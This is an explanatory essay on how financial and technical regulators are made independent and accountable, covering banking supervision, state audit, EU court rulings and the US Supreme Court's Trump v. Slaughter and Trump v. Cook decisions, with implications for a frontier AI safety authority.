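# The independence and accountability of financial and technical regulators, and what they imply for a frontier AI safety authority

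## What independence, accountability and audit mean for a regulator

An independent regulator is a public body that writes and enforces rules for an industry without direct control by elected politicians. Such bodies were once found mostly in the United States, or in a few sectors such as financial markets. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how they spread across countries and policy areas, especially from the 1990s onwards. Because voters do not choose the people who run these regulators and ministers do not direct their daily work, each country has to decide how independent they should be and to whom they answer instead of a minister.

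Suppose a banking supervisor concludes that a mid-sized bank is close to failing. Its loans are going bad, its managers have been slow to admit it, and the supervisor's examiners expect depositors to lose money if the bank operates for another six months. The supervisor intends to revoke its licence. The finance minister wants the bank to stay open because it employs four thousand people in a region with an election in the spring, and because the minister sincerely believes a buyer will turn up.

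The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards, expects supervisors to have the power to close banks. Under its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), a supervisor can revoke a licence when, in its own judgement, a bank is breaking the rules, or is acting or likely to act in unsafe ways that could endanger the bank or the banking system. Because the test covers what a bank is likely to do, it is partly a forecast, and a minister may disagree with the supervisor's forecast.

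Six parties matter here, and they recur in every field of regulation. The regulator makes the decision. In banking it is usually called the supervisor, because supervision means the continuing examination of individual firms, as distinct from writing general rules. The regulated firm, here the bank, is subject to the decision and holds most of the information it is based on. The minister runs a government department and answers to parliament and voters for the economy. Parliament wrote the law that gives the regulator its powers, and can rewrite it. If the bank sues, a court rules on whether the closure was lawful. The state auditor is the public body that audits government for parliament or the public, and it may examine how the regulator does its work, within any limits the law sets.

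Independence concerns who may tell the supervisor what to do before it decides. Accountability concerns who may ask questions afterwards.

### Independence in law and in practice

Independence usually has four parts, including independence in making rules and in supervising firms. The first means that the supervisor decides, for example, how much capital banks must hold against losses. The second means that it decides individual cases, such as whether to close a particular firm. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision calls for both, with full discretion over policy and over any action towards an individual bank.

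The other two parts are independence in appointments and structure, and budgetary independence. The first covers how the head is appointed and removed, and who organises the staff. Under the Basel standard, the head serves a minimum term and can be removed early only for incapacity, misconduct or other reasons specified in law, and the reason must be made public. Budgetary independence matters because a minister who cannot stop a closure can still cut the funding of the office that ordered it. The standard therefore asks for funding that does not undermine the supervisor's autonomy, including money for technology, travel and salary scales that attract qualified staff.

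Each of the four parts of independence is weak without the others. Full legal discretion over bank closures does little to protect a supervisor whom the minister can dismiss at any time. Lawmakers can secure the four parts in several ways, including outright bans on instructions to the regulator, but statutory provisions establish independence only in law.

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) defines an agency's political independence in practice as the degree to which it takes day-to-day decisions without politicians' threats or inducements and without regard to their preferences. Nobody can observe this directly, since a threat may be made by telephone, so the paper uses two proxies. The first is the share of changes of government that are followed by a change of agency head within six months. The second is turnover, which is one divided by the average number of years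 a head stays, so an average stay of five years gives 0.2. Both proxies are crude, because a head may leave soon after an election for private reasons, and a compliant head may stay for a decade.

Hanretty and Koop used these proxies to study regulators in seventeen Western European countries and found that independence in law was an important determinant of independence in practice. The strength of the rule of law and the number of veto players (actors who must agree to a measure) also mattered. For example, a minister in a three-party coalition who wants to punish the bank supervisor may first have to persuade the other two parties.

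Gilardi and Maggetti are more sceptical that legal independence produces independence in practice. They report Maggetti's comparison of sixteen European regulators, in which the link between the two was weakly positive and statistically insignificant. Germany's financial regulator appeared more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's less. They conclude that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. But the sample is small, and the estimated slope of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.43, is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The two findings can be reconciled, because a statute can raise the odds of independence across many agencies and still fail to secure it in a particular one.

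A regulator's independence in practice can differ from its independence in law for ordinary reasons. Hanretty and Koop point out that statutes in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad reserve powers that nobody expects them to use regularly, so the regulator is freer than the text suggests. In other countries, politicians are used to ignoring provisions they find onerous.

A regulator may also lack independence from the firms it regulates. Gilardi and Maggetti measure this separately, using indicators such as how often staff move between regulator and industry and how often the two sides meet. The concern is capture, in which a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of those firms. A supervisor might defy the minister and still leave a failing bank open too long because the bank's managers were persuasive or were likely future employers. Protection from ministers does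 nothing to prevent this, and may make it worse if a regulator that has lost its political patrons looks for allies in the industry.

### Accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is a person or body entitled to an account. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which people apply the word to almost anything good in government.

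In the bank case, the head of the supervisor might appear before a parliamentary committee, explain why the bank had to close, take questions about the rejected buyer and then read a critical report. The consequences can be informal and can come from outside the committee. Bovens counts a ruined reputation as one. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the supervisor is only supplying information.

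Several things that are mistaken for accountability fail this test. Publishing the closure decision on a website is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Asking banks for their views on a draft closure policy is consultation, and it happens before the decision. The Basel standard sets out precisely how the head of a supervisor may be removed from office, but on accountability it requires only published objectives and a "transparent framework", without naming anyone to whom the supervisor must answer.

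Bovens identifies at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative (which includes auditors), professional and social. They apply different standards. A court might find the closure lawful while a parliamentary committee condemns it for the lost jobs, and other banking experts might think it came a year late.

Bovens separates accountability from control, which explains how a regulator can be both independent and accountable. Control includes orders given in advance, while accountability works through explanation after the fact. A minister can therefore have no right to forbid a bank's closure, while parliament has every right to demand reasons for it later. This standard reconciliation is correct as far as it goes, but regulators can anticipate the questions. Bovens observes that actors foresee a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies to avoid it. A supervisor who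 dreads the hearing may leave a failing bank open, or close a sound one to avoid blame. The prospect of questions can then influence decisions much as instructions would. How strongly it does so depends on who asks, what they may ask about and what happens if they dislike the answer. Most serious disagreements about regulators are about those details.

### Three kinds of state audit

State audit is one of the more demanding forms of accountability, because auditors read files as well as hear testimony. Its common standards come from INTOSAI, the international organisation of state auditors, whose *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) distinguishes financial, compliance and performance audit. These three types of audit lead to very different inquiries into the same bank closure.

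In a financial audit, the auditor checks whether a body's accounts are accurate. For a bank supervisor, this means checking whether the supervisor's own accounts correctly record items such as the levies it collected from a bank and the lawyers' fees for closing that bank. The supervisor could pass the audit even if it had closed the wrong bank, because the auditor does not assess that decision.

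In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a body's activities follow the laws, rules and budget that bind it. Under INTOSAI's *Compliance Audit Principles* (2019), this covers much more than the legal checks in a financial audit, which are limited to laws with a direct and material effect on the accounts. If a regulator closed a bank, for example, an auditor could check whether the statutory grounds for closure existed, whether the right committee signed the order and whether the bank received the hearing it was legally entitled to. The audit can also cover propriety, meaning the general principles of decent official conduct, where written rules are missing or plainly deficient. An auditor might therefore examine whether an examiner was quietly discussing a job with a rival bank, even if no rule forbade it.

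In a performance audit, the auditor asks whether a body works economically, efficiently and effectively. INTOSAI (2025) describes economy as keeping down the cost of resources, efficiency as getting the most from them, and effectiveness as meeting objectives. For the bank closure, the auditor might ask whether the supervisor overpaid for outside valuers, whether it assigned its examiners to the riskiest banks, and whether depositors got their money back.

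Performance audits cause most of the friction, partly because the auditor has more control over them. In a financial audit, the supervisor prepares the accounts and the auditor checks them against a settled reporting framework. In a performance audit, under INTOSAI's principles, the auditor normally selects the subject and the criteria and also does the measuring. Suppose an auditor finds that examiners flagged a bank's bad loans two years before it was closed, and that nobody senior read their memo. That is a fault in how the office works, but if the auditor adds that the supervisor should have closed the bank in the first year, that is a banking judgement.

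State auditors do recognise limits. *Performance Audit* (2020), from India's Comptroller and Auditor General, rules out questioning the legislature's intentions and decisions, and confines the auditor to examining how others carry them out. This protects parliament's decision to have a bank closure law, but not obviously a supervisor's decision about when to use it, which is the kind of decision performance auditors examine. Some countries have dealt with this by passing laws that exclude some or all of a regulator's activities from state audit.

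Someone also has to act on audit findings. Some state auditors are courts that can sanction officials, but Bovens notes that many audit bodies can expose mismanagement and suggest remedies but cannot enforce them. In those cases parliament presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. The OECD's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* also treats the executive as the main audited party and makes it responsible for acting on recommendations. This arrangement is weaker for an independent regulator, because a minister who cannot instruct the supervisor about a bank may also be unable to make it adopt the auditor's advice about supervising banks. Parliament can still summon the regulator's head, publicise the failure or change the law, but these measures are slower.

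### Auditing a regulator and auditing a company

All of the audits above examine a public body, but in AI policy "audit" mostly means an examination of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of the safety and security claims made by developers of the most capable AI models, and ongoing evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need deep access to the companies' unpublished information.

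In banking, a private accounting firm audits the bank's accounts, the supervisor's examiners review the bank's loans, and the state auditor, if the law allows, examines the supervisor. INTOSAI describes every public-sector audit as a relationship between an auditor, a responsible party whose work is under examination, and the intended users of the report. When an accounting firm or an examiner inspects the bank, the bank is the responsible party and the supervisor is one of the users. When the state auditor examines the supervisor, the supervisor is the responsible party and parliament is the user.

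The kind of audit depends on whose conduct is being examined, not on who the auditor is. INTOSAI's compliance principles allow for state auditors to examine private bodies in some circumstances, such as companies that receive public grants. A law could require every AI developer to hire excellent auditors and still leave nobody to check whether the public authority that received their reports had read, understood or acted on them.

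### Why finance, reactors, aircraft and AI share the problem

It is harder for a newspaper reader to form a fair opinion on a bank closure than on whether a city collects its rubbish. The same is true, for the same reasons, of licensing a reactor, certifying an aircraft or judging whether an AI model is safe to release.

Regulators make technical decisions. A nuclear regulator has to weigh the chance of accidents that may never have happened at that type of plant, and an aviation regulator depends heavily on tests and analysis that the manufacturer supplies. These decisions are also partly secret, often for good reason. News that a supervisor doubts a bank can start a run that makes the bank fail, and reactor security plans are useless once they are public. Under the Basel standard, a supervisor that holds confidential information from another supervisor should be able to refuse any demand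 for it unless a court orders or a legislature mandates its disclosure. A state auditor who wants such files should therefore have explicit authority in legislation.

Even complete files may not show whether a decision was right. If the supervisor closes the bank, nobody finds out whether the minister's buyer would have appeared. If a regulator keeps a reactor shut, the public sees the effect on electricity bills but not any accident the closure prevented. A bad outcome or a decade without incident is therefore only weak evidence about the quality of a regulator's decisions.

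Frontier AI has all of these difficulties and fewer settled standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments of developers still rely on public information and public products, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of deeper assessments. It also says that auditing is useful only if there are meaningful safety standards to audit against. The same condition applies to audits of the regulator. INTOSAI warns that without suitable criteria any audit conclusion is open to individual interpretation. A state auditor assessing whether an AI safety authority was right to clear a model would need some measure of "safe enough", and the authority under audit may be the only public body in the country trying to write one.

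## The case for forbidding governments to instruct regulators

Closing a failing bank does immediate, public damage. It can prevent a larger loss later, but few voters thank a minister for a loss that never happened. Advocates of a legal ban on government instructions to regulators argue that, because of this difference in timing, even an honest, well-advised minister will tend to keep failing banks open too long, so electing better ministers would not solve the problem.

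### Why a minister waits

Suppose that closing the failing bank today would cost the public €4 billion. If the supervisor waits a year, there is a 40% chance that the bank recovers and costs nothing, and a 60% chance that it collapses and costs €10 billion. The expected cost of waiting is 0.6 × €10 billion, or €6 billion, so closing the bank now saves €2 billion on average.

But the minister faces an election before the end of the year. The €4 billion loss would come before the vote and the €10 billion loss after it, possibly under another party's government. If the minister counts the later loss at half its value, the expected cost of waiting falls to €3 billion. That is less than €4 billion, so the bank stays open. Economists call it forbearance when a regulator leaves a troubled firm alone in the hope that it will recover.

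A less short-sighted minister could make the same mistake. Because 4 is two thirds of 6, waiting looks cheaper to anyone who counts later losses at less than two thirds of their value. Experience won't necessarily correct this, because four times in ten the bank recovers, and then the minister looks shrewd and the supervisor who wanted to close it looks hasty.

By the same arithmetic, the minister would be right to wait if the chance of collapse is below 40%, because waiting is then cheaper even for someone who does not discount later costs. A minister who expects a buyer may have a different forecast rather than a shorter horizon, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. So the case for excluding the minister depends on the supervisor having a better forecast as well as more patience.

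Supervisors may be impatient too. A head who would be blamed for a closure today, and who expects to retire before any collapse, also has a reason to discount the future. If the supervisor discounts the later loss to less than two thirds of its value, they will also delay the closure. Banning instructions prevents the minister's short horizon from influencing the decision, but it doesn't lengthen the supervisor's.

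### Making a promise believable

Forbearance also affects how banks behave before they get into trouble. Bankers would take fewer risks if they believed the government would promptly close any failing bank. But whatever the government announces, they can work out the minister's incentives for themselves. If they expect the minister to wait, they can gamble, keep the profits if the gamble pays off, and count on staying open for another year if it doesn't.

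Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist, generalised this problem in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996). Elected governments find it hard to make credible long-term commitments, because elections shorten their time horizons and a majority cannot bind its successors. Handing the decision to a body outside the electoral cycle makes the commitment more believable. On this view, a regulator that takes the minister's orders may add expertise but not credibility, because everyone knows the minister's preferences will prevail.

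Majone restricted the argument to policies that aim to make society as a whole better off. He thought elected politicians should keep decisions that mainly take from one group and give to another. Bank closures involve both kinds of decision. Closing a bank promptly reduces total losses, but it can also mean that four thousand people in one region lose their jobs this spring.

*Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability* (2002), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Marc Quintyn and Michael Taylor, argues that financial supervisors need independence for the same reason central banks do. A government that controls interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election and accept inflation later, just as one that controls supervisors is tempted to go easy on banks. Quintyn and Taylor cite the banking crises of the 1990s, in which political pressure held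 supervisors back from acting against weak banks. They also insist that independence and accountability should go together.

The crises are suggestive but a poor sample, because studying only countries where banks collapsed cannot show how often ministers interfered in countries where banks survived. The claim needs statistical tests that cover both. The comparison with central banks is also weaker than it seems, because the public can check inflation against its target every month, while a supervisor may do the job badly for years before anyone can tell.

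Still, the argument has persuaded bank supervisors. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision first published its Core Principles in 1997 and has updated them three times. The IMF and the World Bank use them to assess countries, which gives governments a reason to comply even though no treaty requires it. Principle 2 of the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) rules out any government or industry interference that compromises the supervisor's operational independence, and requires legislation to set out that independence. Bank supervisors endorsed this text at their international conference, which is good evidence of what they think they need, though they are not neutral about how much freedom they should have.

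### No-instruction rules

A no-instruction rule bans a regulator from seeking or taking instructions from government, industry or anyone else. Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes one on the European Central Bank (ECB), the national central banks and the members of their decision-making bodies. Article 19 of the 2013 regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor imposes a similar rule on the members of the ECB's Supervisory Board. Both articles oblige governments to respect this independence.

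The ban on seeking instructions serves a purpose because nervous officials often want protection from blame. A supervisor who calls the ministry to ask what it would prefer has let the ministry decide before it has issued any order.

Ministers can evade a ban on instructions by calling them something else, such as consultations or expressions of concern. International standards for securities regulators therefore define interference more broadly. According to the *Report on the independence of National Competent Authorities* (2021) by ESMA, the EU agency for securities markets, the term covers formal or informal contact that affects day-to-day decisions and escapes review or scrutiny. Under this definition, a minister may telephone the regulator if others can later review what the minister said.

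The European Supervisory Authorities (2023), the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, set stricter joint criteria, which are not binding. Under these criteria, supervisors should not seek or take instructions from industry or any part of government, and should not need to consult the government or get its approval for day-to-day operations. Legislation should specify when supervisors and government may share information or consult each other. Representatives of government and industry should not sit on the supervisor's governing body, except that government may be represented where bank rescues or deposit guarantees may involve public funds or financial stability.

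National practice is more mixed. The European Banking Authority (EBA) surveyed bank supervisors, consumer protection bodies, anti-money-laundering authorities and others. The overwhelming majority of the 82 authorities that replied said they were not bound by government instructions (EBA, 2021). But only 47 pointed to legal provisions defining their independence from politics, and 22 were ministries, parts of ministries or bodies under a ministry's authority. Such ties to a ministry were less common among bank supervisors than among consumer protection bodies.

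The EBA did not check these self-assessments. An authority that defers to its minister has little reason to admit it, so the admissions of political influence are more informative than the claims of independence. Five authorities told the EBA that politics directly influenced certain sensitive issues or changes to regulation. Four said that a minister decided matters such as granting or withdrawing some financial firms' licences, the power at stake in the bank example. Luxembourg, home to two of the four, moved that power to its supervisors in July 2021.

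ESMA's survey of securities regulators, also based on self-assessment, found open departures from the no-instruction rule. The German and Norwegian authorities reported that a minister could instruct them, and the Danish authority reported that a minister could instruct it on matters outside its independent supervisory work. Germany's finance ministry could review whether the regulator's actions were lawful and fit for purpose. Yet Gilardi and Maggetti had found Germany's financial regulator to be more independent in practice than on paper. A minister may have the power to instruct but seldom use it, perhaps because using it means taking the blame.

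A further exception applies when public money is involved. Almost all of the authorities that wind up or restructure failing banks told the EBA that they need government approval for measures with a direct fiscal impact or systemic implications. EU law allows this, and taxpayers would expect an elected politician to answer for billions of euros. But the exception covers much of what the forbearance argument is about. In the example, the supervisor might decide alone that the bank was failing, but the minister would still have a say over any response that used public funds.

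### Terms, money, staff and lawsuits

Fixed terms and removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated causes, stop a minister from sacking a supervisor for refusing to cooperate. The joint criteria add the right to be heard before removal and to challenge it in court. Under the same criteria, a change of government should not lead to a change in a governing body's membership.

Of the 82 European authorities in the EBA's survey, 72 reported mechanisms to protect the independence of their heads and boards, and almost all had legal limits on the grounds for removal. A minister can lawfully get around these limits by waiting for a head's term to expire. Terms ran from two to seven years, and most authorities had a renewable five-year term, which gives a head who wants reappointment a reason to please whoever grants it. Governments can also leave the head in place and reorganise the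 authority. More than 40 authorities needed government approval for decisions about their own organisation and structure.

A levy on regulated firms can protect their regulator from budget cuts, but only if the regulator controls the money. Most of the authorities ESMA surveyed were funded entirely by the firms they supervised. Yet most authorities in both surveys needed a government, a parliament or both to approve their budgets, and in some countries the finance ministry collected the fees and decided how much to pass on. ESMA cites the OECD's view that the source of funding matters less than how a regulator's needs are determined and how its money is spent. Three securities regulators could keep surpluses as reserves for the following year, which softens a sudden cut.

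Levies also carry a risk, because they make the regulator dependent on the firms that pay them. Under the joint criteria, a regulator's funding should not give funders undue influence over it. A compulsory levy comes closer to meeting this standard than a fee that a bank could avoid by switching to a more agreeable regulator.

Freedom over staffing matters because a government can weaken a supervisor by restricting its hiring and pay, without interfering in any of its decisions. If examiners earn half of what banks pay, the experienced ones leave, and those who remain rely more on what the banks tell them. Under the joint criteria, supervisors should be free to hire staff and set their pay, and legislation should recognise that freedom. The vast majority of the EBA's authorities controlled their own hiring, but a minority reported limits from government-wide budget rules or salary scales.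 Such limits are hard to challenge as interference, because a pay freeze across all public bodies looks neutral even when it does most harm to the one that competes with banks for staff.

Legal immunity mostly protects regulators from pressure by the firms they supervise. The owners of a closed bank may have lost a fortune, and if they threaten to sue the examiner personally, the next examiner could hesitate. Under the Basel standard, the law protects the supervisor and its staff from lawsuits over anything they do or fail to do in good faith, and from the cost of defending their conduct. The protection continues after they leave the job and also covers outside professionals who carry out supervisory tasks. The joint criteria cover criminal as well as civil liability, so they also protect against a hostile prosecutor.

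Owners can get round immunity by alleging bad faith or gross negligence, and an examiner may spend years refuting the allegation. Some national laws offer less protection. A few authorities told the EBA that their staff had little or no legal protection, and others said that staff could be liable for negligence but didn't explain how they were still adequately protected. Under immunity, people harmed by a careless but honest supervisor may get no damages, though they can still appeal against the decision. The joint criteria call for an independent appeal, during which the decision should normally stay in force if suspending it would make it ineffective.

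### The EU court's "complete independence" rulings

Bank supervisors are independent partly because many of them sit inside central banks or have close ties to them. The EBA notes that central banks' long-established independence has heavily influenced supervisors' arrangements. The EU's highest court has since applied similar ideas to regulators without such ties, beginning with data protection authorities.

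Germany's regional governments oversaw the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data. EU law required those authorities to act "with complete independence". Germany argued that this meant independence from the companies, and that government oversight was just the administration monitoring itself. The European Court of Justice rejected that reading in *Commission v Germany* (2010), holding that complete independence excludes instructions and any other external influence, direct or indirect, including the state's.

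The court gave reasons for distrusting governments in this field. A government may be a partner in the project that processes the data, or may want access to a company's database for tax collection or policing. It may also be lenient with companies that matter to the regional economy, much as the minister in the bank example worries about jobs.

The court based its ruling on the risk of political influence, without requiring proof that any government had interfered. This was partly because authorities might practise "prior compliance", adjusting their decisions to what their overseers seemed likely to accept. Critics think the court should have demanded more evidence from the European Commission, which had brought the case. SCL's *The Independence Illusion* sides with the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule. He had found nothing to indicate that the oversight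 hindered the authorities, and thought the Commission should have to prove that it did. The ruling is weak evidence of how regulators behave, but it is easier to defend as a rule of institutional design, because prior compliance leaves no order or veto that anyone could produce in court.

Germany also objected that democracy requires ministers to direct the administration and answer to parliament for it. The court replied that democracies can have public bodies outside the ministerial hierarchy so long as those bodies obey the law and courts can review them. It agreed that parliament must have some influence over them. Parliament or the government may appoint an authority's managers, and parliament may define its powers and require it to report.

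In 2021 the European Court of Justice went further in a second case between the Commission and Germany, this time about energy. EU directives reserved certain decisions for national energy regulators, including the methods for calculating what companies pay to use electricity and gas networks. German law let the federal government set those methods by ordinance. *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, describes ordinances so detailed that they specified which price indices and interest-rate benchmarks to use. The court held that this breached the regulator's independence. As White & Case read the judgment, even the national parliament may not restrict the powers the directives reserve for the regulator.

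This time the court answered the democratic objection by claiming that detailed EU legislation, itself the product of a democratic process, already bound the regulator. It also claimed that the reserved powers rest on technical and specialist assessment and leave no discretion for political decisions.

The second claim is hard to accept as it stands. Methods for setting network charges affect who pays for the network, and people can reasonably disagree about that even when they agree on the engineering. The claim also fits awkwardly with the 2010 ruling, in which the court said the data authorities must strike a fair balance between privacy and the free movement of data. Striking that balance is a value judgement, yet the court protected it from ministers. A better defence of both rulings would be that some value judgements are safer with a body that has no stake in the outcome, but this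 is a bolder claim than saying no political choice exists.

White & Case call the court's view highly problematic and warn that, in practice, companies have little protection against a bad decision if parliament may not write the rules and judges barely review the results. German courts already gave the energy regulator wide discretion, asking little more than whether another method would have been clearly superior to the one it chose. The German law firm Becker Büttner Held also warned of a "super-agency" that would largely set and apply its own law, as Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator* reported.

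Neither judgment gives regulators a general right to independence. The court was interpreting particular directives, and in the energy case it relied heavily on how detailed the EU legislation was. A regulator in a field where lawmakers have written few rules could not use that reasoning.

### Whether the pressure just moves

Sceptics reply, with some reason, that a determined government will get around such a ban by putting pressure on regulators through budgets and appointments. Most authorities in the EBA's survey needed outside approval for their budgets, and the executive or the head of state generally chose their boards. The court treats government appointments as compatible with complete independence. EU law also leaves countries considerable freedom over who makes appointments. *Independence of Regulatory Authorities in the Energy Market* (Szafrański, 2021) discusses a ruling that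 an EU directive did not prevent Slovakia from withdrawing its president's power to appoint and dismiss the energy regulator's head.

But budgets and appointments are clumsy tools for saving one bank, whereas a government can instruct a regulator about a single bank in a one-minute telephone call. A budget cut usually has to wait for the next budget, and it weakens the supervision of every other bank as well. Appointments come up rarely, and a five-year term has a one in ten chance of expiring within any given six months.

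The protections also don't have to be unbreakable. By the minister's own reckoning, closing the bank costs €4 billion and waiting costs €3 billion, so waiting is worth €1 billion. If the scandal and litigation from sacking the supervisor would outweigh that for the minister, the closure will go ahead. This defence weakens as banks get larger, because waiting is worth €10 billion to the minister for a bank ten times the size, while the scandal may be no greater. Legal independence should therefore be most reliable for small and mid-sized banks and least reliable for the largest, whose failure is also most likely to need public money and hence the minister's formal consent.

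Reappointment is a harder problem, because a head who hopes for a second term may do what the government wants without being threatened. A non-renewable term removes that hope, but it also means the head will have to look for another job, quite possibly at a bank. About half of the EBA's authorities had cooling-off rules that restricted where some former board members or staff could work for three months to two years. A supervisor that already has a no-instruction rule would probably gain more from giving its head a single long term, followed by a paid cooling-off period, than from a more strongly worded ban on instructions.

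## The case for keeping regulators under elected control

If a supervisor closes a bank and four thousand people lose their jobs, they can vote against the finance minister but not against the supervisor. If the law kept the minister out of the decision, electing a new one won't change how the supervisor treats the next bank. Defenders of elected control think this is a serious defect, even when the supervisor was right to close the bank.

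### Coercion, value choices and blame

A regulator can revoke a licence, impose a fine or shut a plant, and the firm has to comply. Courts check whether such orders are lawful, but the law usually leaves the regulator to choose between several lawful decisions. Supporters of elected control argue that, in a democracy, whoever makes that choice should be accountable to the people it affects.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over an alleged product hazard. An administrative judge sided with the company after a full trial. Before dropping the case, the commission vacated the judge's ruling so that other firms couldn't use it in their defence. This is one case, told by a campaigning law firm, but it shows what an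 agency can do to a company without any elected official having to defend it.

Expertise doesn't remove the need for a political choice. The supervisor's examiners can estimate that a bank has a 60% chance of collapse, but they can't determine from their training how much money next year is worth four thousand jobs this spring. An engineer can estimate the chance of a reactor accident, but not how much cheap electricity would justify the risk. Even the complaint that ministers discount later losses too heavily depends on there being a correct discount rate, which nobody can work out from a bank's accounts.

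Another argument for elected control is that it helps voters know whom to blame. Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires possible consequences, and the most obvious one is losing the job. A regulator whom nobody can dismiss can also be useful to politicians, because a minister who privately welcomed the closure can tell the region that the government had no control over it. Alexander Hamilton made a similar point in 1788, when he argued that dividing executive power makes it hard for the public to know whom to punish for a bad decision.

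These arguments show that regulators need some link to voters, but not what kind. The US Supreme Court has now chosen one of the most demanding kinds, letting the president dismiss the heads of most regulators for any reason.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The 1914 law that created it let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection at the same agency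 ninety years earlier.

That precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), arose when President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who disliked the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC exercised no executive power and had only "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" functions in aid of Congress and the courts. Over the following decades, Congress created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

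The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled that precedent on 29 June by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs other officials to help exercise it. Because those officials are using the president's power, he argued, the president can answer for them only if free to dismiss them. Roberts cited the First Congress, which treated removal as the president's power when it set up the first government departments in 1789. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent to fire a postmaster.

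The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties, and the court had already classed all three activities as executive. Under the ruling, any agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power. That includes almost every regulator, and it would include a new federal AI safety authority with power over developers.

Critics call this reasoning the unitary executive theory. *A President Unbound*, in the *California Law Review*, attributes the theory to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including Roberts, and points out that the court explicitly rejected it in 1988.

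Roberts also denied that independence produces neutral experts. In his view, agencies that escape the president's control often become more subservient to Congress. Humphrey himself was an independent commissioner but no technocrat. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes him as a former congressman with close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had recently investigated. One appointment from 1925 is weak evidence about regulators today, but removal protection keeps a president's appointees in office whether or not they know the subject.

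Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution's text supports no general rule of removal at will, and that the 1789 debate was about whether the president had a removal power at all, not whether Congress could limit it. She also thought the majority had treated accountability to the president as the only value, when continuity and impartiality matter too. Presidents already had other ways to influence the FTC, such as naming its chair and shaping its budget, and the agency's priorities had shifted between administrations.

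Sotomayor conceded that nobody knows whether presidential control will work better, but she saw this uncertainty as a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians. The democratic argument can therefore also be used against the ruling, since an elected Congress passed the FTC's removal protection and an elected president signed it. Defenders of the ruling can answer that a law from 1914 shouldn't bind a president elected in 2024.

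But the ruling also limits future voters' choices. Gorsuch, who joined the majority, suspects that Congress might not have given these agencies such broad powers had it known that presidents would control them. Taking the powers back would probably require a two-thirds majority in both chambers, because a president who wants to keep them can veto the bill. He also worries that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third.

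The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of commissions at will. The ruling doesn't settle whether Congress can still protect more junior officials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, considers the ruling's language exceptionally broad and thinks it could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. In the bank example, this would extend the threat of dismissal from the head of the supervisory agency to the examiner who wrote the memo about bad loans.

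### The Federal Reserve exception

In August 2025 Trump also tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. William Pulte, a federal housing official, had written a letter accusing Cook of claiming two homes as her principal residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. Less than half an hour after Pulte posted the letter on social media, Trump posted that Cook must resign. Five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal, although her term runs to 2038 and the law allows removal only "for cause".

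On the same day as the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that courts can review whether the president has cause. He set a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. He also held that a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before removal, and that a social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet this requirement. The court did not decide whether the accusation against her was true or would justify removing her.

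Roberts feared that a lower threshold for removal would let a president use any misstep as a pretext, and that governors would vote with this in mind. The European Court of Justice had the same worry about data protection authorities when it warned of "prior compliance". The concern applies equally to an FTC commissioner deciding whether to sue a president's ally, but the commissioners still lost their protection in the *Slaughter* ruling.

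Roberts cited history to justify treating the Federal Reserve differently. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and put both largely beyond the president's control. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Hamilton had warned that the mere suspicion of political manipulation would destroy the First Bank's credit. The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve as these banks' successor and held that its governors' protection from removal is constitutional.

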